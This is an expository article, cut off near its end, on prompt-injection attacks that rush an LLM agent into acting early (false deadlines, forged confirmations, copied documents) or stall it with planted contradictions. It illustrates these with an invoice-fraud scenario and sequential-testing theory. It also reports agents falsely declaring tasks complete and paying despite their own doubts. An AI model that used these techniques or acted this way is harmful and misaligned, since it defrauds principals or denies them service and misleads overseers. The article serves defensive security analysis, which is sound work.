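# Attacks on an agent's stopping time: forcing early commitment and flooding with doubts

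## What it means to attack when an agent stops

An AI agent that carries out tasks for someone must repeatedly decide whether it knows enough about what that person wants, or should learn more before acting. An attack on the agent's stopping time interferes with this decision. An outsider can hurry the agent into acting on too little evidence, or raise so many doubts that it keeps checking and asking and never finishes the work. The subject draws on computer security and on the branch of statistics that studies when to stop collecting data.

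### One invoice, two attacks

The owner of a small company might put an AI assistant in charge of paying invoices. The assistant can read the company's mail and files, look up suppliers, write to people and release payments. One morning it reads a message saying the owner wants the next invoice from a regular supplier paid into the supplier's new bank account.

Suppose a fraudster wrote the message and added that the supply contract lapses within the hour. The assistant looks up the invoice number, finds that it exists, and pays. Without that deadline, it would also have written to the supplier at the address on file and asked the owner, and either step would have exposed the fraud.

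Now suppose the message is genuine. The supplier has changed banks, and the owner wants the new account paid. But someone who wants the supplier to go unpaid has planted documents in the company's shared folder: a letter with one account number, a form with another, and a notice that withdraws both. The assistant asks the owner, gets an answer, finds a document that seems to conflict with it, and asks again. Nobody steals anything, but the invoice passes its due date while the assistant is still checking.

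The owner is the assistant's *principal*, the person or organisation whose wishes it should serve. *Claude's Constitution*, in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, uses the word in much the same way, for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The assistant is an *LLM agent*, a large language model that runs in a loop of reasoning, using tools, reading the results and deciding whether to continue. *Evidence of intent* is anything the assistant reads as a sign of what its principal wants. Here that covers the message, the supplier's file, the owner's replies and the planted letters, because the assistant cannot tell on sight which of these are honest.

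A *stopping rule* determines when an agent stops gathering evidence and acts. Statisticians write it as a condition on the evidence received so far, but few LLM agents have a written rule, so theirs has to be inferred from what they do. The *stopping time* is the number of checks, steps or questions after which the agent stops, and it varies with the evidence. The stopping time is one in the rushed payment, and it grows in the stalled payment for as long as contradictions keep arriving. Forced premature commitment is an attack that makes the agent act before it has the evidence its task requires, while clarification flooding supplies doubts or ambiguities so that the agent keeps checking, asking or waiting.

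Both attackers used *prompt injection*, in which an outsider tries to steer an agent by placing text in material it reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database engine can keep commands apart from data, but a language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so nothing in the model firmly separates the owner's instructions from a stranger's. The post gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove the flaw.

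Developers try to train models to resist such text. Anthropic asks Claude to treat instructions inside emails, documents and search results as information rather than as commands it must follow. This probably helps less than one might hope against attacks on stopping time, because they can work without instructions. The planted letters contain none, and the fraudster's deadline is a claim about the world. An assistant that treats the deadline purely as information still has to decide how much it can check in an hour.

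### How an agent's loop ends

The software around the model passes it the task and everything read so far. The model answers with plain text or with a tool call, which is a structured request to search a file, send a message or make a payment. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes the whole back to the model. Something has to end this cycle, and Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTrap*, describe three arrangements:

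- the model judges its own work, and the loop stops when it declares the task complete;
- the model replies without requesting another tool, and the software takes that reply as the final answer;
- something outside the model confirms completion, such as a software test, a comparison with a known answer or a person's approval.

According to Xu and colleagues, most production systems stop when the model judges the task finished or makes no tool call. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) surveyed 17 widely used toolkits for building agents. Thirteen stop on a signal that the model generates and three on logic that the surrounding software computes; the documentation for the last was unclear. Wang and colleagues chose the toolkits to cover the field and did not sample them at random, so the count does not estimate the share among all deployed agents. The survey includes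 the toolkits of OpenAI and Anthropic, where a reply with no tool call ends the run.

When the model's output determines whether the agent stops, anything in the model's context can affect that decision, including the fraudster's message or the planted letters that sit alongside the owner's request. Treating a missing tool call as the signal to stop is no safer than asking for an explicit verdict, because the choice to request another tool comes from the same reasoning. Wang and colleagues show that a change in circumstances can greatly alter a model's verdict even without an attacker. In scripted tasks on nine deployed models, they withdrew a tool that the task still needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The share of checkpoints at which the models wrongly reported the task complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the state of the task was the same. They made both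 changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

An outside check weakens this link, provided the agent cannot tamper with it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) routes the completion decision to a check that the working agent cannot write to. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026), a fixed program compares every required claim in the agent's answer with the recorded tool results before the agent may finish. However, such a check needs a reference to compare against. Liu's program establishes that the records support the answer but, as Liu states explicitly, not that the records are true, and a planted letter is also a record. A test can confirm that code runs or that a total adds up, but only the owner can confirm whether they want this account paid. For questions of intent, the outside check therefore often requires asking a person, which is the step that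 clarification flooding multiplies.

Designers usually add hard limits as well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a cap on steps (typically 20 to 50), a budget, a detector for loops that make no progress, and a stop on fatal errors. It counts none of these as success, which requires a verifier to confirm the goal. A cap limits how much computing the stalled payment uses, but the supplier still has not been paid.

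An agent can also commit to an irreversible action before its loop ends. The assistant commits the company's money when it makes the tool call that releases the payment, but the loop continues until it has written its report. For an agent that can take such actions, the stopping time to watch is the number of checks it makes before the irreversible call.

Questions cause the opposite mismatch, in which the software stops while the user's task is still open. When the assistant replies to its owner with a question, the reply contains no tool call, so many toolkits end the run. Wang and colleagues found that OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, records any reply without a tool call as a finished task, even though it has a separate status for being stuck. In their own trial, with software that stopped whenever the model made no tool call, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model replied with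 text when it needed to act.

### Wrong stopping without an attacker

Agents often stop at the wrong moment even when nobody is attacking them. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a study of agent failures, defines "premature termination", in which the agent stops before meeting the conditions for finishing, and "termination miss", in which it continues after producing the final answer. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a related failure, the infinite agentic loop, in which model outputs or tool results keep a costly cycle going without an effective bound. In a telecom task from Wang and colleagues, the model stopped prematurely, declaring the job done when the measured connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second and the customer needed at least 200.

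An agent that is good at a task can still misjudge whether it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 episodes in simulated houses. It scored whether the model achieved the required state separately from whether it then correctly reported being finished. Models that did about equally well at the physical task differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in overall success. The simulation gave no feedback and used one type of environment, so the size of the gap may not carry over to office work.

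With a baseline this uneven, an attack has to show up as a difference from what the same agent does when left alone. Xu and colleagues build this into their definition. If *T* is the step at which the agent would normally stop and *T′* the step at which it stops under attack, they count the attack as successful when

*T′* > *α* · *T*, with *α* greater than 1.

The threshold *α* sets how much extra work counts as success. A corresponding test for forced premature commitment would compare the checks the agent makes on the same task with and without the attacker's text. It would also have to establish whether the task called for the missing checks, since skipping a redundant look-up does no harm.

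### Attacking the stopping time and attacking the conclusion

Much of the work on prompt injection concerns attacks that change what the agent concludes. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, gives an example close to the invoice case, in which hidden text in a legitimate-looking invoice causes a financial assistant to replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's. The assistant may read as many documents as usual but still end up with the wrong number.

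The payment can stall without any such error. The owner wants the new account paid, and the assistant may rate that as the most likely reading throughout. It still does not pay, because each contradiction seems to call for one more check. The attacker can also rush the payment without changing the assistant's estimate. Suppose that after one look-up the assistant puts the chance that the request is genuine at nine in ten, with or without the deadline. That is too low for a change of bank details, so without the deadline the assistant writes to the supplier, but under the deadline it accepts those odds and pays. Both attacks change how much evidence the agent gathers without having to make it believe anything false about what its principal wants.

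Some experimental evidence suggests that an agent's doubts do not always delay its actions. *ScamWorld* (2026) is a test environment that exposes web-browsing agents to online fraud. After raising a concern, agents went ahead anyway in 328 of 1,433 episodes that involved a payment (about 23%), but in only 3 of 360 that involved credentials, card details or access to a wallet. These figures do not isolate the effect of time pressure, but they show that how often an agent acts despite its concerns depends heavily on the kind of action.

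The two targets overlap, because an attack on stopping time can consist entirely of lies. A false deadline gives the agent a false belief about the consequences of waiting, though not about what the owner wants. The planted letters are also false.

An agent that is rushed usually also takes the wrong action. The fraudster intends this, because a quick payment to the right account would earn the fraudster nothing. The false deadline prevents the check that would expose the other lie, that the account belongs to the supplier. Many real cases of forced premature commitment probably combine two such false claims, one about the conclusion and one that keeps the agent from testing it.

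The "Fake Confirmation" attack in *FinVault* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, is a borderline case between attacks on an agent's beliefs and attacks on its stopping time. Forged messages or injected instructions lead the agent to skip mandatory confirmation steps. The agent makes an error of belief when it accepts an untrusted signal as confirmation. But the benchmark counts the attack as successful when the approval goes through without the required checks, so it measures when the agent stopped, regardless of whether the request deserved approval.

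To tell whether an attacker hurried the agent or persuaded it, researchers therefore have to count the agent's checks as well as record whether the money reached the wrong account. The two attacks need different remedies. Finishing the usual checks would have saved the hurried assistant, but an assistant that has mistaken hidden text for a command may copy the attacker's account number however many times it rereads the invoice.

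### What the attacker can do, and what suffers

The attacker can write to something the agent will read, such as an inbox, a shared folder, a web page or an outside service's response. The attacker cannot change the agent's code, tools, developer instructions or model weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Xu and colleagues make these assumptions and also assume that the attacker knows the type of task but cannot watch the agent work, so must prepare the text in advance. An attacker who exchanges emails with an invoice assistant is slightly better placed, because the assistant may send them questions that they can answer.

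Published papers differ from this standard in what they let the attacker do. Xu and colleagues also let the attacker publish a malicious plug-in for others to install, which reaches further than a letter in a folder. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) lets the attacker add only a few words to the transcript of what a robot hears, without changing its camera images or its task. *Asking Forever* (Coalson, Fang and Hong, 2026) assumes a much more powerful attacker, who retrains the model or corrupts its stored parameters. Its results are evidence about how a tampered model behaves, and only indirectly about what an email can do to an untampered one.

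Forced premature commitment makes the agent's action less correct, which security specialists classify as damage to integrity. Clarification flooding damages availability, the principal's ability to get any service from the agent. The owner of the stalled company also loses time to repeated questions and money to computing costs and late fees. These losses are easy to underrate because each question looks prudent on its own. Anthropic asks Claude to seek clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity, but the same document warns that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. An attacker who can manufacture ambiguity that looks genuine can bring these two pieces of guidance into conflict.

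The outcome then depends largely on the *safe default*, the action the agent takes when the question remains unresolved, such as holding a payment or handing the task back. Holding the payment defeats the fraudster with the false deadline but gives the person who planted the contradictory letters what they wanted.

"Forced premature commitment" and "clarification flooding" are descriptive names, and researchers use others. Xu and colleagues use "termination poisoning" for planted text that makes an agent judge a finished task unfinished. Coalson and colleagues use "turn amplification" for a model prolonging a conversation, mainly with clarifying questions, without completing the task. Steinberg and Gal use "semantic denial of service" for halting a robot with phrases that sound like safety alerts. All three terms describe delaying or stopping an agent. The closest term in these works for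 hurrying an agent past its checks is *FinVault*'s "Fake Confirmation", which names one technique and doesn't cover simply giving the agent a false deadline.

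## Theory: how a stopping rule works and which inputs an attacker can change

To stop checking a request at the right moment, an agent has to weigh how likely the request was to be genuine before any checking, how reliable the checks are, how much harm a mistake would do, and how much time and other resources one more check would take. Statisticians worked out in the 1940s how an ideal decision-maker should do this. Few LLM agents do this calculation, but it gives a standard for judging them and shows which quantities an attacker would want to forge and how much each one changes the stopping time.

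### A running score between two thresholds

Wald (1945) set out the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After every observation, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or takes another observation.

In the invoice case, the two hypotheses are that the owner wants the payment to go to the new account and that the owner does not. Suppose the assistant considers them equally likely at the start. Each check, such as a call to the supplier or a search of the owner's mail, points to one hypothesis and is right with probability 0.8, whichever hypothesis is true. Suppose the checks are also independent, so a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the next more likely.

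A result that favours the payment is then four times as likely when the owner wants it (0.8) as when the owner does not (0.2). This factor of four is the result's likelihood ratio. The ratios of independent results multiply, so their logarithms add. Each favourable result adds log 4, about 1.39, to a running sum, and each unfavourable result subtracts the same amount. The *sequential probability ratio test* continues until the sum reaches either a lower threshold, where the assistant refuses, or an upper one, where it pays.

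Every step here has the same size, so the sum amounts to the number of favourable results minus the number of unfavourable ones. This difference is called the lead, and the assistant stops when the lead reaches *h* in either direction. If *h* is 3 and the first check favours the payment, the second contradicts it and the next three favour it, the lead runs 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, and the assistant pays after five checks. By then the odds that the owner wants the payment are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%. Choosing *h* therefore sets the *confidence threshold*, the degree of certainty the rule requires before the assistant acts.

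Two formulas describe how the test performs. With *r* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25,

error rate = *r*^*h* / (1 + *r*^*h*)

expected checks = (*h* / 0.6) × (1 − *r*^*h*) / (1 + *r*^*h*)

Both follow from results in *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, for tests in which each observation multiplies or divides the likelihood ratio by the same fixed number. The first formula restates the final odds. At 64 to 1, the assistant is wrong once in 65 cases. The second uses Wald's identity, by which the average final lead equals the average number of checks times the average change per check. Each check moves the lead towards the truth by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 steps on average. At *h* = 3, the lead finishes three steps on the right side in 98.5% of cases and three steps on the wrong side in the rest, which averages 2.91. Dividing 2.91 by 0.6 gives an average of 4.85 checks.

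In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that, under each hypothesis, no test with error rates as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer observations on average. A designer who keeps the error rates fixed therefore cannot speed up decisions on genuine requests by taking longer over fraudulent ones. However, the proof assumes that the observations come from one of two known distributions, and an attacker who plants documents breaks that assumption.

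### What another check is worth

The test does not specify where to set the thresholds. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) sets them by weighing the cost of taking the wrong action against the cost of sampling. It gives explicit solutions for problems with two possible actions and a sampling cost proportional to the number of observations, as in the invoice example.

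Suppose each error costs the company 1,000, whether the agent makes a payment the owner does not want or refuses one the owner wants. Each check costs 10 in computing, staff time and delay. The expected total cost is 1,000 times the error rate plus 10 times the expected number of checks. The last column of the table gives the total when each check costs 80.

| Lead required (*h*) | Error rate | Expected checks | Total cost, 10 per check | Total cost, 80 per check |
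|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guess at once) | 50% | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 210 | 280 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.94 | 88 | 294 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.85 | 64 | 403 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.61 | 70 | 533 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 8.32 | 84 | 666 |

At 10 per check, the assistant does best with *h* = 3. Requiring a lead of four would save about 11 in mistakes but add about 18 in checks.

The *value of information* is the most that a decision-maker should pay to see evidence before acting. The assistant would lose 500 on average by guessing at once, so certainty about the owner's wishes would be worth 500 to it. Evidence has value in this sense only if it might change what the assistant does. The lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* set out a basic theorem that waiting for such evidence is always better than acting now if the evidence costs nothing.

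Computer scientists apply the same idea to an agent's own reasoning. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's definition of the value of computation as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally, minus the cost of the computing. The agent acts when no computation has a positive value. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that the expected number of computations for an ideal agent of this type is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the assistant, this limit is 500/10, or 50 checks.

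The test can use either of two rules. A *fixed-confidence* rule stops at a set level of certainty, whatever the checks cost. A *cost-weighing* rule uses the stakes and the cost of checking to work out the level. In this example, an assistant told to reach 98.5% certainty behaves the same as one that minimises its total cost, as long as nobody interferes.

Researchers who build LLM agents have begun to favour the second approach. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe confidence thresholds as brittle because designers must tune them for each task. Their agent instead weighs the expected gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. In four domains, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 utility points where questions carried a high burden. The assistant in *Rational Clarification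 by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) likewise asks only if the value of asking, minus the burden, exceeds the value of acting immediately. Because such a rule adapts to circumstances, false information about them can also change when the agent stops asking.

### Forging the cost of delay

The *cost of delay* is what the agent believes one more check or question costs its principal. The fraudster who writes that the supply contract lapses within the hour is trying to inflate this estimate. Suppose the message convinces the assistant that each check costs 80 when the true figure is still 10. By the last column of the table, stopping at a lead of one costs 280 and stopping at a lead of two costs 294, so the assistant makes a single check and acts on the result. Its error rate rises from 1.5% to 20%. The true expected cost to the company is 210, more than three times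 the 64 expected without the message.

The assistant has reasoned correctly from a forged input. An auditor who checked its arithmetic would find no errors, and a better reasoner with the same false belief would stop at the same point.

The best lead changes in jumps as the believed cost of a check rises. It is three for costs between about 6.5 and 23, two up to about 73, and one up to 300. Above 300, the assistant guesses without checking. A mild exaggeration may therefore achieve nothing, since doubling the believed cost from 10 to 20 leaves the assistant's behaviour unchanged. Only the ratio between the cost of a check and the cost of a mistake matters, so the attacker can also lower the believed cost of a mistake. Convincing the assistant that the bank can reverse most of a wrong payment, so that a mistake seems to cost 125 instead of 1,000, has the same effect as the false deadline.

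Understating the cost of a check is much less effective than overstating it. An assistant that believes a check costs only 1 requires a lead of five, makes 8.3 checks on average and costs the company 84. Beyond a lead of two, each extra step in the required lead removes roughly three quarters of the remaining errors, so even very cheap checks soon stop being worthwhile. The exception is an assistant that believes checks are free. By the theorem on free evidence, it should keep checking as long as some future run of results could change its decision. In this model some run always could, so it should never stop.

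A message that sets a deadline usually also claims that refusing would do damage. The example sets the loss from either mistake at 1,000, but a lost contract might cost far more. If the assistant believes that a wrong refusal costs 9,000 and a wrong payment 1,000, paying is the better choice when the probability that the owner wants it exceeds 10%. That probability is 20% after a single unfavourable check, so an assistant that had to act then would still pay.

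*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) works through a case of real urgency. An elderly patient in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and a program must either recommend a mechanical ventilator now or keep calculating the probability of respiratory failure. An unnecessary ventilator may mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia, while delay in a true emergency may mean cardiac arrest. In their model, the benefit of treatment declines with time, so the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile also changes as the program deliberates. A program that ignored delay would be dangerous. The people who build such a program specify how much harm delay does, but an invoice assistant may take that estimate from an email written by the person requesting payment.

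*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) gives language models a puzzle in which one of several boxes holds a prize. The agent may look inside boxes before choosing one, but each look multiplies its reward by a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1. The best policy is to choose as soon as the probability that a particular box holds the prize exceeds *γ*, so *γ* sets both the penalty for delay and the confidence threshold. An agent that knows *γ* is 0.95 waits until it is more than 95% sure. If an attacker convinces it that *γ* is 0.7, it chooses once it is more than 70% sure.

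Forged urgency leaves one trace, the confidence at which the assistant acted. After its single check, the hurried assistant is 80% confident and is right 80% of the time. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, notes that, in general, the best final decision given the evidence in hand does not depend on the rule that ended the search. If the assistant records its confidence honestly, the log will show that it approved a change of bank details at 80% confidence, which a reviewer could notice.

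A fixed-confidence assistant would ignore both the fraudster's false deadline and a real one, because its stopping rule doesn't account for the harm of waiting. Its greater weakness is how it responds when the checks get worse.

### Degrading the evidence

An attacker who cannot make delay look harmful can instead make checks less informative. Suppose someone fills the company's shared folder with documents that support either account at random, so that five in six checks land on one of them. The other checks are still right 80% of the time, but average accuracy falls to 55%. A favourable result then multiplies the odds by only 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, instead of 4.

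What happens next depends on the rule and on whether the assistant knows that its checks have become worse.

| Assistant's response | Lead required | Expected checks | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows, and insists on its old confidence | 21 | 204 | 1.5% | 2,053 |
| Knows, and weighs cost | 2 | 4.0 | 40% | 441 |
| Does not notice | 3 | 8.8 | 35% | 442 |

The fixed-confidence assistant needs a lead of 21 to reach odds of 64 to 1, which takes about 204 checks. It eventually gets the right answer almost every time, but it spends over 2,000 on checks to avoid a mistake that would cost 1,000. This is clarification flooding if many of those checks are questions to the owner.

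The cost-weighing assistant calculates that further checks would help little and stops at a lead of two. It makes slightly fewer checks than before the attack, about four instead of 4.85, and acts when it is only 60% sure. The same planted documents stall one assistant and make the other act on weak evidence. An attacker who wants a specific outcome needs to know which rule the target follows.

The contrast between the two assistants grows as the evidence gets worse. At 51% accuracy, the benefit of a single check exactly equals its cost, so below that level the cost-weighing assistant guesses without checking. At 51%, the fixed-confidence assistant would need about 5,000 checks to reach the same confidence as before.

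An assistant that does not notice that the evidence has become poorer continues to require a lead of three. It makes nearly twice as many checks as before and is 98.5% confident in its answers, but only 65% of them are right. Unlike with forged urgency, its recorded confidence would mislead a reviewer. Its total loss is still almost the same as that of an assistant that notices and adjusts, because choosing the best moment to stop recovers almost nothing when the evidence is this poor.

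Recognising the planted documents would help far more. An assistant with *provenance*, reliable information about who sent a message and through which channel, could discard the worthless results. It would still need six checks to obtain one useful result, so each useful result would cost 60. At that cost, its best lead is two, which gives an error rate of 5.9% and a total cost of 235. The attack would still do damage, but roughly half as much as when the assistant knows only that its checks have become less reliable on average.

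An attacker can more directly plant a few results that all point the same way. If the fraudster supplies one forged confirmation that the assistant counts as an ordinary check, the chance that the assistant pays a request the owner does not want rises from 1.5% to 6.2%. Two raise it to 25%, and with three the assistant pays before it makes any genuine check. Like the forged confirmations in *FinVault*, this attack changes the assistant's belief as well as its stopping time.

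### Contradictions that cancel out

An agent that weighs cost can still be vulnerable to clarification flooding. The assistant in the earlier example has checks that are right 80% of the time, and it stops at a lead of three. If an attacker can arrange for each favourable result to be contradicted by the next document, the lead moves from 0 to 1 and back to 0 until the documents run out.

Each time the lead returns to zero, the assistant faces the same decision as at the start. Guessing would cost 500 on average, and continuing appears to cost only 64, so it continues. It does not count the money it has already spent. *The sequential probability ratio test* notes that in honest testing, too, the cost of earlier observations "is already lost", and the next one may still be worth taking. After 100 checks the assistant has spent 1,000, as much as a wrong payment would have cost, and the lead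 is still zero.

The limit of 50 expected checks does not prevent this, because it is an average over the results the agent expects to see. Hay and colleagues give an example, modelled on Wald's test, in which the ideal policy has no fixed maximum number of computations and can use more computation on a decision than the decision justifies. With honest evidence, the assistant would still be undecided after 20 checks in only about one case in 740, so a stalemate of that length is a sign that something is wrong with the evidence.

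An agent that tracks only its lead cannot use that sign. It would need to reconsider its assumption about how reliable the checks are, or its designer would need to impose an external cap. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) studies tests designed for an opponent who chooses each observation after seeing the earlier ones.

### Looking only one check ahead

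The assistant that requires a lead of three counts the value of all the checks it might still make. This value is hard to compute in realistic problems, so a common shortcut is to ask whether making one more check and then acting would be better than acting now. Hay and colleagues call this the myopic policy and note that it tends to stop too early.

In the invoice example it stops after the first check. Suppose that check favoured the payment. Paying now carries a 20% chance of a mistake, an expected loss of 200. A second check would also be favourable with probability 0.68, which would reduce the expected loss to 59. With probability 0.32 it would be unfavourable, which would put the assistant back at even odds and an expected loss of 500. The average is

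0.68 × 59 + 0.32 × 500 = 200,

the same as before the check. The second check appears to be worth nothing and costs 10, so the assistant pays.

The calculation is correct about a single further check. Whatever the second result, refusing would never be strictly better than paying, so that check could not improve the decision. Two more checks could, because two unfavourable results would make refusing the better choice. They would lower the expected loss from 200 to 104 at a cost of 20, but a myopic assistant, which looks only one step ahead, never considers them. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic policy performs a computation, the ideal policy does too, so a myopic agent may stop too soon but never continues too long.

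Even without an attack, this short-sighted assistant has an error rate of 20% and a total cost of 210, the same as the planning assistant under the false deadline. Sending it the false deadline changes nothing, because when it believes each check costs 80, the first check is still worth making and the second still is not. An experimenter who compared its behaviour with and without the message would record a failed attack, although its decisions were already as poor as a successful attack would have made them. A test of forged urgency therefore has to report how well the agent checks when it is not under attack, as well as how much the message changes its behaviour.

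### What the model leaves out

When two hypotheses are fixed in advance, every result favors one over the other. Real requests can have more than two readings. The owner might want the supplier paid on another date, for only part of the order, or into the old account until the bank confirms the new one. A planted document can introduce a reading that the assistant had not considered, and earlier checks may have no bearing on it. For example, after the notice that withdraws both account numbers, the assistant may have strong evidence for the new account over the old one but none on whether either is valid. An attacker can therefore prolong the checking by continuing to add hypotheses, without contradicting any earlier result. The two-hypothesis test cannot represent this attack.

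The model also assumes that checks are independent, but three documents in a shared folder may all derive from one forged letter. If the assistant counts them separately, it reaches a lead of three and calculates odds of 64 to 1. Together they are only as informative as one check, so the correct odds are 4 to 1. The assistant stops after three look-ups at 98.5% confidence, with a true error rate of 20%. Copying a document takes an attacker very little effort, so this may be an easier way to make the assistant commit too early than inventing a deadline.

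Language models compute none of this explicitly, which is the largest gap between the theory and real systems. *CaRT* (2025), a paper on teaching agents when to stop gathering information, reviews earlier work showing that good stopping depends on accurate estimates of value, and that off-the-shelf language models struggle to predict their own chance of success even in fairly simple settings. On factual questions, Ding and colleagues found a typical gap of about 62 percentage points between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, which a statistical correction reduced to about 3. They also found that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, could follow the best policy in the box puzzle when given the probabilities. Without such help, agents in more realistic tasks failed to balance cost against uncertainty. The models seem able to do the reasoning, but the inputs are missing or badly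 wrong.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on their own assessment of the evidence in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave seven agents questions to answer with a search tool and, in some conditions, secretly replaced every result with an irrelevant paragraph. The agents called 97% to 100% of these results useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

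A stopping rule with a high threshold could also produce a long search, so Zhang and colleagues looked for a more specific sign. They compared agents at the same step of the task, some of which had seen only useless results and some of which had seen a useful one earlier. If an agent adds up its judgments, it should be more likely to give up on the tool when it has seen only useless results. The four open-weight models they tested were 2 to 11 percentage points less likely to do so. When the surrounding software instead counted the useless results and required an answer after five, agents that had seen only useless results were 33 to 37 points more likely to give up. The models could judge individual results, but they did not combine those judgments into a decision to stop.

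The models' stopping time did change with the limits and prices stated in the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues stated a budget of eight actions and a tool was failing, the three smallest models gave most of their answers on the eighth action. With a budget of sixteen, they moved their answers to the sixteenth and were no more accurate. When the prompt stated a price per search, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence, although its success rate in that condition was good.

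These statements came from the experimenters and were true within the task, so the results do not measure an attack. But they suggest that a forged deadline could affect a language model differently from the ideal assistant. The ideal assistant weighs a false penalty for delay against its evidence, and a moderate exaggeration does not change its behaviour. A model that times its answer by the stated limit lacks this protection, and an attacker who could alter that limit might make it stop as early or as late as they chose.

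## Theory: sequential decisions against an opponent

In the calculations so far, an opponent changed the input to a stopping rule designed for honest evidence. Statisticians have also designed tests for use when someone may tamper with the evidence, and have proved how well these tests can perform. Each proof assumes some limit on the opponent, such as how far they can distort an observation or how many sources they control. Economists have studied parties who influence only how long someone keeps looking, without changing the evidence.

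### An opponent who chooses the quality of each observation

In an ordinary sequential test, each hypothesis corresponds to one distribution of observations. Modak and colleagues give each hypothesis a set of distributions instead. Before each observation, an opponent who has seen all the earlier ones picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's set, and the observation is drawn from it.

In the invoice case, an honest check is right with probability 0.8. Suppose the opponent can lower this probability to as little as 0.6, choosing the value separately for each check. The chance of a favourable result then lies between 0.6 and 0.8 if the owner wants the payment, and between 0.2 and 0.4 if the owner does not.

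The test keeps two running sums of log-likelihood ratios, one for each hypothesis. The first sum uses the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart when the first hypothesis is true. The second uses the hardest pair when the second hypothesis is true. The designer measures this difficulty with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, D(*p*‖*q*), which is the average log-likelihood ratio that one observation contributes when *p* is the true distribution and *q* the alternative. D(*p*‖*q*) and D(*q*‖*p*) can differ, so the two sums may use different pairs. The test stops when either sum reaches its own threshold, and it accepts the hypothesis which that sum supports.

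When a check has only two results, both sums use the same pair, here 0.6 against 0.4, and the second sum is the negative of the first. The assistant can therefore count its lead as before, but a favourable result now multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, instead of 4.

This test limits both delay and error, whatever allowed moves the opponent makes. If the first hypothesis is true, the first sum rises on average by at least the divergence of the hardest pair with every observation, which limits the delay. Under the same hypothesis, the chance that the second sum ever reaches a threshold *θ* is at most 2^−*θ* (with logarithms to base 2), which limits the error.

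To be sure of odds of at least 64 to 1, the assistant now needs a lead of 11 where 3 used to be enough. Its error rate is then at most about 1.1%. The lead moves towards the truth by an average of at least 0.2 per check, so the average number of checks is at most 11/0.2, or 55, however the opponent varies their quality. An assistant that kept to a lead of 3 would be wrong 23% of the time if the opponent held every check at 60% accuracy. But when nobody attacks and every check is right 80% of the time, a lead of 11 takes about 18 checks on average, compared with 4.85 for a lead of 3.

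The main theorems concern *error exponents*. If the chance of a mistake falls roughly as 2^(−*En*) with the number of observations *n*, then *E* is the error exponent, and a larger *E* means faster learning. Each kind of mistake has its own exponent. A test with a fixed number of observations can improve one exponent only by lowering the other. Modak and colleagues prove that a sequential test can reach the best value of both at once. The chance that it runs past *n* observations also stays below any level the designer chooses, provided *n* is large enough, so this kind of opponent can slow the test but not stall it. In the invoice case, the divergence drops to about a tenth of its honest value, so at very low error rates the worst opponent makes the assistant do about ten times as many checks.

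The required size of *n* matters for an agent that makes only a few checks. If the designer sets the thresholds at half of what the divergence would allow, the proof's bound on the chance of overrunning falls below 5% only at about 2,400 checks. The true chance is much smaller than the bound, but a guarantee that needs so many checks is of little use for an invoice. The limit of 55 on the average is more useful because it doesn't require a large *n*.

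### How much power makes the truth unlearnable

The opponent in this model could not carry out the attack that contradicts every favourable result and keeps returning the lead to zero. They choose how reliable a check is, not its result, and even the least reliable check they can choose favours the truth six times in ten. To hold the lead around zero, they would have to lower reliability to one half.

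Pan, Li and Tan (2022), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*, treat this limit explicitly. Their decision maker chooses among any number of hypotheses, *M*. The opponent knows which one is true and alters each observation at random with probabilities they choose, for example by turning a fifth of the favourable results into unfavourable ones. The altered distribution must stay within a distance Δ of the original, and the decision maker knows Δ.

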